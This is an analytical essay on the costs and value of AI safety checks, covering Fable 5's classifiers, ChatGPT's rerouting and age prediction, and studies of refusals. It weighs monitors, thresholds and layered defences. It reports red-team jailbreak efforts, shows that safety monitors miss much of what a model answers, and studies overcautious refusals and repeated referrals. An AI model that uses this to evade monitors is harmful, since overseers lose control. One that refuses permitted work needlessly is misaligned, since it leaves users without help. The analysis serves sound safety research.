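The 60% cut is relative to the "previous safeguards on Fable 5", which the July classifier had made stricter. If that classifier had raised interventions by half, a 60% cut would leave them only 40% below their level at launch.

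Anthropic published more evidence about what its classifiers miss for this update than for the biology one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in an internal test, and that the model was about as hard to break as Fable 5 under automated attack. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. They produced a working exploit in four sessions, but each time they needed a second, weaker model for the critical steps.

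The card also compares how often each model blocks purely defensive coding, using real traffic from two older models. Fable 5.1 blocked much less of it than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because it is better at cyberattacks than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, so its users still get more false positives.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes it as the company's most capable model for technical work, including the sciences. The model kept strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, so scientists in some fields still can't use all the capabilities the page advertises.

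### Costs passed to customers

Fable 5's safeguards also involve data retention, a drawback that fallback rates don't measure. Anthropic began keeping all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days, even when customers used them through another company's cloud. It wanted to use the data to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. The company promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

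A bank or hospital that had relied on Anthropic storing nothing had to accept the change or do without the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it would have had to hand over its secret test questions.

Anthropic relaxed this requirement in September. Its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will let customers keep the data in cloud storage that they control, and by default their own staff will do any human review. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in stages from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retained. The new system protects privacy better, but customers will have to do work that Anthropic would otherwise do, and presumably pay for the storage.

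A request alone does not show who sent it, so specialists whom the classifiers block can apply for verified access. The Cyber Verification Program offers some Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions for defensive security work, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos models. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and keeps the other safeguards in place.

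Applicants have to go through vetting and then wait. In June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to join a biology programme "in the coming weeks". By September 1, twelve weeks later, it had enrolled the first participants and expected to open enrolment to other scientists soon. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of organisations in the United States, so even a trustworthy biologist in another country could not use it for research.

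Verification might also have limited the damage in June. If Anthropic had already known its users' nationalities, it could have kept serving those whom the export controls did not cover. But checking every user's identity would burden millions of people whose requests never trigger a classifier, so verification makes more sense for the small group who need the blocked abilities.

### Would waiting have been better?

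Anthropic's defence is that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed Fable 5's release by "weeks or months". The biology update, which came 59 days after the launch, gives a rough idea of the delay. Had Anthropic waited for it, no user would have had Fable 5 during those 59 days. Instead, the model was available for 40 of them despite the suspension, and fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback at launch.

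The argument holds even for many of the people the classifiers blocked. A biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 would have used Opus 4.8 anyway if Anthropic had delayed Fable 5, and could still use the new model for other work. The exceptions are customers who lost work when a task stopped halfway, or who built a product on the API and found that it refused their users' requests.

The defence assumes that Anthropic could only choose between broad classifiers and a later release. Anthropic could also have started earlier on the rules it spent several weeks rewriting after the launch. It doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards only in the month before the release, so more of this work might have been possible sooner. Some of it probably needed real traffic, because a company can't easily predict which harmless questions its users will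 ask.

The defence is also less persuasive the longer a restriction lasts. A patient who wanted help with a lab result waited about two months for a classifier that would usually allow the question. Virologists and drug developers without verified access were still getting answers from Opus when Fable 5.1 came out in September.

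## ChatGPT's rerouting of sensitive conversations and its age estimates

Anthropic built Fable 5's classifiers to stop users from harming other people, while some of ChatGPT's checks exist to protect users who seem to be in distress or under 18. OpenAI passes a distressed user's messages to a different model, and it gives someone it judges to be under 18 a more restricted version of ChatGPT. It does not usually block either group. A wrong flag can still upset users, because it treats a stable adult as someone in crisis or as a child.

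### Switching models in the middle of a conversation

By September 2025, ChatGPT had a router, software that chooses between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon use the router for safety too. When ChatGPT detected signs of "acute distress", it would send the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. In OpenAI's tests, its reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate.

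OpenAI began testing the system later that month, and users complained. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, reproduces the reply from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who acknowledged "strong reactions to 4o responses". GPT-4o was an older model that some people had deliberately chosen. Turley said ChatGPT may switch models when a conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch is temporary and made separately for each message, and ChatGPT names the active model when asked.

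Turley's description is much broader than the original plan. A person who writes about a dead pet or a divorce raises an emotional topic but may not be in acute distress. The switch is also easy to miss because users have to ask which model is answering, whereas Anthropic's apps show a notice when Fable 5 falls back to another model. A user who chose GPT-4o for its manner might notice only that the replies suddenly changed. That change may be hardest on people who are emotionally attached to the chatbot, including some of those OpenAI most wants to protect.

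OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on October 27, confirmed that ChatGPT was still moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and described an update to GPT-5, then the default model. Clinicians found that, in difficult conversations, the updated model gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o on psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance.

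Those figures give a rough idea of what a distressed GPT-4o user gains from the switch. They probably don't apply to a typical sensitive message, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. The answers are also hard to judge, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. People who already used GPT-5 got the improvement without rerouting, so a router's mistakes didn't affect them.

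In 2026, OpenAI added "safety summaries", which carry warning signs of self-harm or harm to others from earlier conversations into later ones. In the company's tests on everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries, so the summaries appear to make little difference to ordinary users on average. There could still be problems for the few people whose earlier messages the system misread, since the mistake could now carry over into a new conversation, and an average might not reveal them.

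### Why most flags for distress would be wrong

The October 2025 post estimates how often ChatGPT users show three kinds of warning sign. The last column of the table applies the base-rate formula to the message figures. It uses two invented rates, assuming that a check detects 95% of the relevant messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Flags that would be correct |
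|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 4.5% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 2.8% |

At a base rate of 0.05%, a million messages include 500 with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The check would catch 475 of them and wrongly flag 9,995 others, so fewer than 1 flag in 20 would be correct. OpenAI compares its system to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even when it is highly accurate.

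The false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.05% for half of the flags to be correct. This is hard to achieve because people also mention suicide in song lyrics, coursework, crime fiction and jokes.

The base rates are uncertain, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. If its system wrongly counted 0.02% of all messages as suicidal, and the company did not correct for this, those errors would make up 40% of the reported 0.05%. The suicide figure for users counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

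Whether such a check is useful depends on what happens after a flag. With the invented rates, there are about 21 wrong flags for every correct one. If each flag adds a short note with a helpline number, and a user who doesn't need it takes five seconds to skip it, the wrong flags take up less than two minutes of users' time for each correct flag. That is a small burden if the note occasionally leads someone to call.

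If each flag blocked the conversation instead, 21 people would lose their answers. The suicidal user would also lose the conversation, and might have nobody else to talk to. A more accurate check would block fewer of the 21 but would still block the suicidal user, so blocking can be the wrong response even when the flag is correct.

Rerouting falls between these two. The user still gets an answer, though it may take longer and have an unfamiliar tone. If the second model handles ordinary messages nearly as well as the first, OpenAI can reasonably reroute many harmless messages to catch the few that need it. The September and October posts do not include figures for how many messages the system reroutes or how often it does so by mistake.

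Other interventions need better precision than rerouting. ChatGPT can notify parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's when it detects acute distress. A false alarm could frighten a family and reveal something the teenager wanted to keep private, so it makes sense to reserve these notifications for a much smaller group than the router covers.

Even a gentle suggestion can become tiresome when it is repeated. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), researchers wrote messages from simulated users who had suicidal thoughts and repeatedly turned down referrals to help. In 698 of 2,550 conversations (27%), the chatbot kept making referrals through all ten refusals. Persistence may be right for someone in danger, but a novelist whom the system had misjudged would get the same suggestion ten times, and the five-second estimate would no longer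 apply.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI began using age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the model uses how long an account has existed, what times of day the person is active, how they use ChatGPT over time, and the age they gave. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a person talks about. The prediction can override an adult's date of birth given at sign-up. It can also change, so ChatGPT may reclassify someone after months of treating them as an adult.

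Users whom ChatGPT estimates to be under 18 see less graphic violence and less content that promotes risky challenges or extreme dieting. ChatGPT also restricts sexual, romantic or violent role play and depictions of self-harm for them. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it gives them this safer version. Adults who get it may never notice the restrictions unless they use ChatGPT for something like writing horror stories.

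The consequences of being judged a minor grew in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) described a separate version for everyone the system places under 18. If a student appears to be taking a shortcut on homework, this version can direct them to a study mode that offers guiding questions instead of a quick solution. It also suggests breaks and avoids romantic language. These features may help a 15-year-old, but a 20-year-old university student misjudged as a minor could have trouble getting a direct answer. The one clear benefit for a misjudged adult is that OpenAI shows no ads to these accounts.

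To correct a wrong age estimate, users must prove their age through Persona, an outside company linked from the account settings. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or, in some cases, both, and deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the images, and stops predicting the user's age once Persona has verified it.

In January, OpenAI promised that people wrongly placed in the under-18 version would "always" have a fast and simple way to correct the error. By November, it had qualified that promise on its help page. If a new prediction moves adults out of the adult version, they get an email and a prompt, and can verify their age at any time. Other users have to check whether their account offers verification, so some misjudged adults apparently can't correct the error this way. Because of a fault, the mobile apps also showed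 the option to people who could not use it.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported soon after the launch that some adults were stuck in the teen version, and that users saw the verification step as an invasion of privacy. These adults can regain full access by sending a selfie or ID, but this gives a company personal data they would not otherwise have shared. Those who refuse stay in the teen version unless the prediction changes.

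OpenAI's launch post and help page give no error rates. The Decoder, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says the system classified about 12% of minors as adults. It also reports about 100 million weekly users under 18, which would mean the system misses about 12 million minors each week. The 12% rate does not show how many adults end up in the teen version.

To see how large that number could be, suppose a hypothetical service has 100 million users under 18 and 900 million adults, and its age check misses 12% of the minors. If it wrongly flagged 1% of adults, 9 million adults would get the teen version, and 91% of its flags would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 5%, 45 million adults would get the teen version, and 66% of its flags would be correct. Most flags are correct in both cases because minors make up a much larger share of users than messages about suicide do of all messages.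 But a wrong age estimate affects every later conversation until someone corrects it, rather than just one reply, as a wrongly rerouted message does.

An adult mistakenly placed in the teen version has a reason to complain, but a 15-year-old mistakenly placed in the adult version may be happy there. Complaints alone would therefore make the system look too strict, no matter how many teenagers it mistakes for adults.

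OpenAI also had a reason to make the check stricter. It planned an "adult mode" with erotic content, and a check that misclassified 12% of minors as adults could have opened it to millions of teenagers. The company's advisory board on wellbeing reportedly voted unanimously against the plan, and OpenAI postponed it indefinitely. Lowering the threshold for treating someone as a minor would reduce these errors but put more adults in the teen version.

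### How people rate refusals and partial answers

Several studies have measured how people react when a chatbot refuses to answer, a harsher outcome than rerouting. For *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States. Each participant saw eight exchanges with a chatbot, imagining a harmless motive for half and a malicious one for the rest, and rated the prepared responses on seven-point scales. The table shows the average scores for a full answer and how much the scores for other responses differed.

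| Response | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
| Partial answer | −1.41 | −1.21 | +1.11 |
| Refusal with an explanation | −2.68 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −2.74 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.98 | +2.85 |

A partial answer lowered satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. An explanation also helped, but much less. Participants' imagined motives barely affected their ratings, and even those playing malicious users preferred full answers. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to which requests a chatbot should refuse.

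The effects may be larger than they would be in a real product. The questions looked harmless by themselves, such as how to make fire without matches or why a balanced diet is healthy, so refusing to answer them must have seemed absurd. Participants also had no real need for the answers and could not rephrase their questions.

Zheng and colleagues designed their partial answers to be vague without admitting that anything was missing, yet participants rated them about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. Some participants may not have realised that the chatbot was withholding information. The same kind of concealment made Fable 5's restriction on AI development so unpopular once people learned of it. OpenAI's safe-completions also leave out dangerous details, but a model can do that and still tell the user that it has left something out.

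Explaining refusals may help only when they are rare. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared responses. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the responses were refusals, with or without a reason. With two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance.

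In these cases the chatbot refused because it lacked reliable information, not because of a safety rule, so the refusals implied nothing about the user. Other research suggests that people resent safety refusals more. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two answers to the same prompt. Normal answers won 36% of the time, refusals for technical reasons 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. Voters were more forgiving when the prompt was highly sensitive or the refusal was detailed and relevant to it.

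People who dislike a refusal do not always dislike the product. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in their overall rating of the chatbot, which covered trust, usefulness and intention to use it again. This held even for the group that had 22% of its questions refused. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did.

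Zheng and colleagues found a large drop in willingness to use the chatbot again, but they asked immediately after each response. Nahar and colleagues asked after all 18 responses, when participants had also seen at least 14 answers. The second method is closer to how people judge a product they use every day, though neither can show whether they would stop using the chatbot.

### Whether annoyed users leave

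A company could refuse requests at random to measure how many users it loses when it refuses, but for risky requests it would have to answer some that it would normally refuse. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoids this problem by using the randomness in how language models write. The same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer an almost identical one in another. Comparing what the two users do next gives an estimate of the refusal's effect, provided the two cases don't differ in any other important way.

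The study applied this method to 15 models in two public collections of chatbot conversations and measured whether the user sent another message after the first response. Some models appeared in more than one sample, and 13 of the 19 combinations of model and sample gave precise enough estimates. A refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points in seven of these combinations and had no clear effect in the other six.

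People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the response, so a simple comparison of refused and answered users would have been misleading. For one model, Koala-13b, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but the adjusted difference was only 3 points and could have been due to chance. Without this adjustment, a company could wrongly conclude that its safety checks had driven users away.

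The effect also depends on who is using the model. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced continuation by 7.6 points in general traffic but by only 2.9 points in a sample with many more risky prompts. With GPT-3.5, refused users in the risky sample may have continued more often, but 78% of their non-empty follow-up messages repeated or escalated the refused request. Those users stayed to get past the refusal, so continued use does not always indicate satisfaction.

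As a rough illustration, suppose that a check wrongly refuses 0.05% of a million opening messages, or 500, and that each refusal lowers the chance of the conversation continuing by 7.6 percentage points. About 38 fewer conversations would continue, or 760 fewer if the false-positive rate were 1%. Kireyev warns against applying the measured effects to consumer products, because the two collections contain many enthusiasts and testers. The study also stops at the end of a conversation, so it can't show whether people who gave up on a chat came back later or whether those who kept arguing cancelled their subscriptions.

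Some users may take their refused requests to another company's model. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used choices between pairs of models to estimate how moderation affects market shares. In their analysis, the strictness of commercial models lets weaker open models compete for risky prompts. They modelled this effect and did not count customers who left. If distressed users behave similarly, an unwelcome intervention could send some of them to chatbots with less protection.

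## When another check is worth its cost

Before adding another check, a company has to weigh the harm it would prevent against its drawbacks, and lost conversations are only one of these. Many safety plans rely on defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection in case one fails. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

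### The break-even rule

A new check prevents harm only if an exchange is harmful, the existing layers miss it, and the new check catches it. The existing layers include the main model's own refusals, so flagging a request that the model would have refused prevents no additional harm.

Let b be the base rate, m the share of harmful exchanges that the existing layers miss, and r the share of those misses that the new check catches. The check then prevents b·m·r misses per exchange, and each miss does harm H on average. On the other side, c is the cost of compute and waiting per exchange. The check also wrongly blocks a share f of exchanges that the other layers would have let through, at a cost of K each. It pays if

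b·m·r·H > c + f·K.

Dividing the right-hand side by b·m·r gives the cost of preventing one miss. The check pays if a miss does more harm than that.

Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful and the existing layers miss 10% of those. Out of a million exchanges, ten are harmful and one gets through. A new check catches half of such misses, costs $0.0001 per exchange to run, and wrongly blocks 0.05% of exchanges, with each wrong block costing $0.50. Over the million exchanges, running the check costs $100 and its 500 wrong blocks cost $250. The company and its users therefore pay $350 to prevent an average of half a miss, or $700 per miss prevented.

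| Version of the check | Cost per million exchanges | Misses prevented per million | Break-even harm per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $350 | 0.5 | $700 |
| Catches only 5% of the remaining misses | $350 | 0.05 | $7,000 |
| Fallback cuts the cost of a wrong block to $0.05 | $125 | 0.5 | $250 |
| Costs nothing to run | $250 | 0.5 | $500 |
| Makes half as many false positives | $225 | 0.5 | $450 |
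| Makes users wait 0.2 seconds, at $10 an hour | About $900 | 0.5 | About $1,800 |

The running cost is realistic, since several of the guard models that Waibl and colleagues tested cost about $0.0001 per check or less. At that price, wrong blocks cost more than computing, and halving them saves more than making the check free would. The delay from waiting for a check can cost more than both, which is a good reason to run the check in parallel with the main model.

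One-off costs also raise the break-even figure. Spreading $1 million of development over a billion exchanges adds $2,000 to it, but over 100 billion exchanges adds only $20. The base rate of harmful exchanges matters even more. If one exchange in 1,000 were harmful, the same check would pay for itself whenever a miss cost more than $7. A company can therefore justify a check on biology questions, where harmful exchanges are more common, even if it could not justify the check on all traffic. Such a check will probably also produce more false positives, though.

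### Setting the threshold

Most checks produce a score, and the company chooses the score at which they block. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends choosing whichever decision has the lowest expected cost. If an exchange has probability p of being harmful, letting it through costs p·H on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)·K. Blocking is cheaper when

p > K / (K + H).

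If a miss costs $700 and a wrong block costs $0.50, the company should block any exchange with more than a 0.07% chance (about 1 in 1,400) of being harmful. Nearly all the exchanges close to that threshold are harmless. Elkan gives a similar example of a bank reasonably declining a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

If a fallback lowers the cost of a wrong block to $0.05, the threshold drops to about 1 in 14,000, so the company should block more exchanges. This is part of the case for the wide safety margin on Claude Fable 5.

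The threshold rule gives the best setting for a check, but a company still needs the break-even rule to decide whether to run the check at all. The running cost c is the same at every threshold, and it may exceed the benefit even at the best one.

A guard model's score also can't be used directly as the probability in the rule. Developers often train guards on data that is about half harmful, while in the example only one exchange in a million is both harmful and missed by the existing layers. Elkan shows how to correct for this difference. A score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1 on the balanced training data, but only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm on the real traffic. This is below the 1-in-1,400 threshold for blocking, which corresponds to a score of about 99.86%. The correction assumes that harmful exchanges look the same in the training data and the real traffic. They may not, because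 the existing layers have already removed the obvious ones from the traffic.

The harm from a missed output also differs between subjects. A missed phishing email may do $50 of harm and a missed answer about a pathogen may do far more, so a single threshold for both would be too strict for phishing or too lenient for pathogens.

### Checks that repeat one another's mistakes

Layering safety checks is appealing because their failure rates multiply if they fail independently. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), one safety technique fails 1% of the time, but a set of independent techniques fails only once in ten billion times. Independence also matters for the break-even rule because it affects r, the share of remaining misses that the new check catches.

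If the existing layers and the new check each miss 10% of harmful exchanges, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

r = 0.9·(1 − ρ).

If the checks' errors were independent, the new check would catch 90% of what remains. Yang measured a median correlation of 0.43 between language models judging agents' actions. At that correlation, the new check would catch 51%, close to the example's 50%. The 5% case corresponds to a correlation of about 0.94.

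*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured this share more directly. Karne gave the open model Gemma 4 31B several wordings of 647 harmful requests and recorded which ones it answered at least once in eight tries. Karne also ran seven monitors on the same requests, each set to flag 1% of harmless conversations. The two middle columns below cover the wording that got the most requests answered, with 340 answered and 307 refused. The last column covers 344 requests that the model refused in one wording but answered in another.

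| Monitor | Caught: requests the model refused | Caught: requests the model answered | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Latent Guard (reads activations) | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |

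Every monitor performed better on requests that didn't need monitoring. Assuming a 1% false-positive rate and the example's other figures, gpt-oss-safeguard would pay for itself only if a miss cost more than about $9,300, and Llama Guard 3 only if a miss cost more than about $130,000.

Adding a second monitor helped little. The best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests instead of 153, but it wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless conversations. gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when set to the same false-positive rate. When Karne combined all seven monitors and held their total false-positive rate to 1%, the combination missed 184 requests, more than the best monitor missed alone.

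The cause appears to be that the model and the monitors all relied partly on wording to recognise harm. The monitors checked only requests, so a check on the model's answers might have caught some of what they missed. Two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer to 297 of the 344 requests.

In a study of agents, Yang converts a joint miss rate P into an equivalent number of independent layers, ln P / ln g, where g is the typical miss rate of one layer. Two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, while a judge combined with pattern rules was worth 1.8 to 2.1.

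Yang also added layers to panels of three judges, counting referrals to a human as misses. Each panel missed 19 to 32 of 560 dangerous actions. The pattern rules caught 17 to 28 of the missed actions, while a fourth judge caught at most 13 and in one case none.

A layer's own accuracy was a poor predictor of how much it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing the panels had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which on its own missed 86% of dangerous actions, caught two or three of each panel's misses. The advantage of combining rules with judges was smaller on another team's test set, where the rules' and judges' errors were about halfway between independent and fully overlapping.

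Language models make similar mistakes on other tasks too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. With k judges and an average error correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

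k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. The best judge alone scored 71.8% and the panel 72.0%, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel. These panels decided by majority vote, whereas any one of several independent blockers can stop an exchange, so the 2.2 votes do not translate directly into a miss rate.

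Correlations between pairs of models can also hide failures that all the models share. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models failed on the same 5.2% of one set of mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. But at least one model was right on each of 130 graduate-level science questions. A company should therefore run all its checks on the same harmful examples and count how many examples get past every check.

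### What makes errors more independent

Buying checks from different companies does not guarantee that the checks will make different errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, but that more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

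Making two checks more independent may prevent few of their shared mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs of open models on true and false statements. With one kind of probe, choosing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but shared mistakes rose slightly. A more independent second model can make more errors of its own, which cancels the benefit.

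Gorbett and colleagues also found that the errors of two probes on different models were about as correlated as the errors of two models' written answers. Anthropic found that a probe and a guard model complement each other, but its guard model reads text. The benefit therefore probably comes from combining the two methods rather than from using probes.

A new check can also add independent judgement if it uses different inputs. For example, an output check examines what the model wrote, which can reveal a problem even when the request looked harmless. Different training data can also help if it covers cases that the existing checks miss. People may be another source of independent judgement. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three language models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

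Another check has little value if all it does is disagree with the first. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), the guard models MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly closely, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama Guard agreed less with either of them, scoring 0.30 to 0.34, but the tested version caught only 4% of the requests that the model answered.

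Adding a specialised detector can also worsen overall performance. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a small guard model, reports that adding a jailbreak detector to the model's general safety and harm classifiers lowered the average F1 score from 87.7 to 87.3, because the extra false positives outweighed the extra correct detections. The default settings therefore leave the detector out.

### When nobody can price the harm

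For the worst harms, nobody knows H with any confidence. Suppose an engineered pandemic would cost $1 trillion. If one missed exchange in 100 million led to such a pandemic, the average miss would cost $10,000, and every version of the check in the table would be worth its cost. At a rate of one in 10 billion, the average miss would cost $100, and no version would be worth it. Experts could easily disagree about the rate by that factor of 100.

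The break-even figure is still useful, because it is easier to judge whether a miss does more than $700 of harm than to estimate its exact cost. A company can also compare two checks against the same threat without pricing the harm. A check that prevents a miss for $250 is better value than one that does so for $700. Alternatively, the company or a regulator can set a maximum miss rate and look for the cheapest way to meet it.

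Every threshold for flagging requests implies a price for missing a harmful one, even if the company never states it. Google's researchers selected their probes using weights that, at a base rate of one harmful request in 10,000, make one miss count as much as about 1,000 wrong flags. If a wrong flag costs $0.50, the implied cost of a miss is about $500.

### Attackers who try again

The rule so far treats each exchange separately, but an attacker can keep trying. If a new check lowers the success rate of each attempt from 10% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts falls only from 99.5% to 92%. Attackers also learn from failed attempts and can share a method that works, so the real benefit may be even smaller.

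Tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed show that a miss rate can depend heavily on the attacker. One guard model let through 3% of attacks of one kind but 19% of another, even though the second attacker had about a thirtieth as many tries. A probe that caught 89 of 100 undisguised harmful requests caught none of 300 that an attacker had adapted to it. When the researchers attacked four pairs of checks, no pair let through fewer attacks than its stronger check did alone. The models were old and easy to attack, but a company that took r from a fixed test set could also get it wrong with newer models.

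A better measure of a check against determined attackers is how much longer it makes an attack take. In Anthropic's tests, participants found four universal jailbreaks for the separate input and output classifiers, which took an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates. Cunningham and colleagues report only one for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. One case is weak evidence, but an attacker who needs nearly four times as long may give up or be noticed before succeeding.

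Account-level review makes repeated attempts riskier. Suppose a company suspends an account after three blocked attempts. The attacker then has to succeed within three attempts, and the new check lowers the chance of that from 27% to 14%, nearly halving it, as it did for people who tried only once. Attackers can open new accounts, so suspension works best where accounts are hard to obtain.

Suspension would also affect some innocent users. With a false-positive rate of 0.05% and flags spread at random, about 1 in 6,500 people who send 200 queries a month would get three or more flags. On a service with 100 million such users, that is about 15,000 people a month. Biologists and security researchers would reach three flags much more often, so a person should review the account before the company suspends it.

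Delayed checking can supply the evidence for such reviews. Because it runs after the user has the answer, it adds no wait and cannot wrongly block anything. It comes too late if one answer does all the damage, but it can stop someone who needs many answers over several days. However, human review of the example's 500 false positives per million exchanges would cost $1,000 at $2 per flag, four times what the wrong blocks cost. If staff reviewed only accounts with three flags in a month, they would see fewer than one innocent account per million exchanges, assuming again that flags are random.

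### Who pays and who benefits

The break-even rule adds up everyone's costs and benefits, but a company has most reason to consider its own. It pays for the computing, while wrong blocks mostly hurt harmless users. Much of the benefit goes to people who may never use the product. ChatGPT's checks for distress are an exception, because they are meant to protect the same users they interrupt.

Suppose a miss does $10,000 of harm, of which the company bears $100 through legal costs and damage to its reputation. The check that breaks even when a miss costs $700 is well worth having for society, but the company would lose money on it.

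A company can also be too strict. If a wrong block costs a user $0.50 but costs the company only $0.02 in lost revenue, the company breaks even on the check when a miss costs it $220. If a miss costs it $300, the company gains from using the check, even if such misses do no wider harm and users lose more than the company gains. The risk of a government suspension, like the one that followed the suspected bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, gives a company another reason to block too much.

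Competition also weakens the case for a check. If 80% of blocked attackers get equally good help from another company's model, the check prevents only a fifth of the harm it otherwise would, and its break-even figure rises from $700 to $3,500. The company also bears a cost that its competitor avoids. Competition matters least for the most capable models, which attackers can't easily replace, and for checks that add only about 1% to computing costs.

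Minimum standards would reduce both problems because competitors would bear similar costs and attackers would have fewer alternatives. Waibl and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice already name risks that safeguards should reduce, including help with weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The research on shared errors suggests that a standard should limit how often the whole system misses, rather than prescribe a number of checks. Otherwise, a company could comply by adding near-copies of a check it already had. A standard should also limit wrong refusals, since the people refused have little say in how strict the checks are. Such a standard would do little about open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

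### Spending the money on retraining instead

Over a billion exchanges, the check in the example costs $350,000 and prevents 500 of the 1,000 remaining misses. Retraining the main model would be better value if it prevented more misses for the same total cost, or the same number for less.

Retraining the main model compares better with a separate check as traffic grows, because the cost of retraining does not grow with traffic. The separate check would cost $35 million at 100 billion exchanges, but only $3,500 at 10 million, which would pay for very little retraining. A company that rents its main model usually can't retrain it freely anyway.

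The cost of retraining also includes any new over-refusals it causes. If the retrained model wrongly refused another 0.05% of requests, that would cost $250,000 over a billion exchanges and leave only $100,000 of the budget for the retraining itself. That $100,000 would also have to cover testing whether the model had lost skills in other areas.

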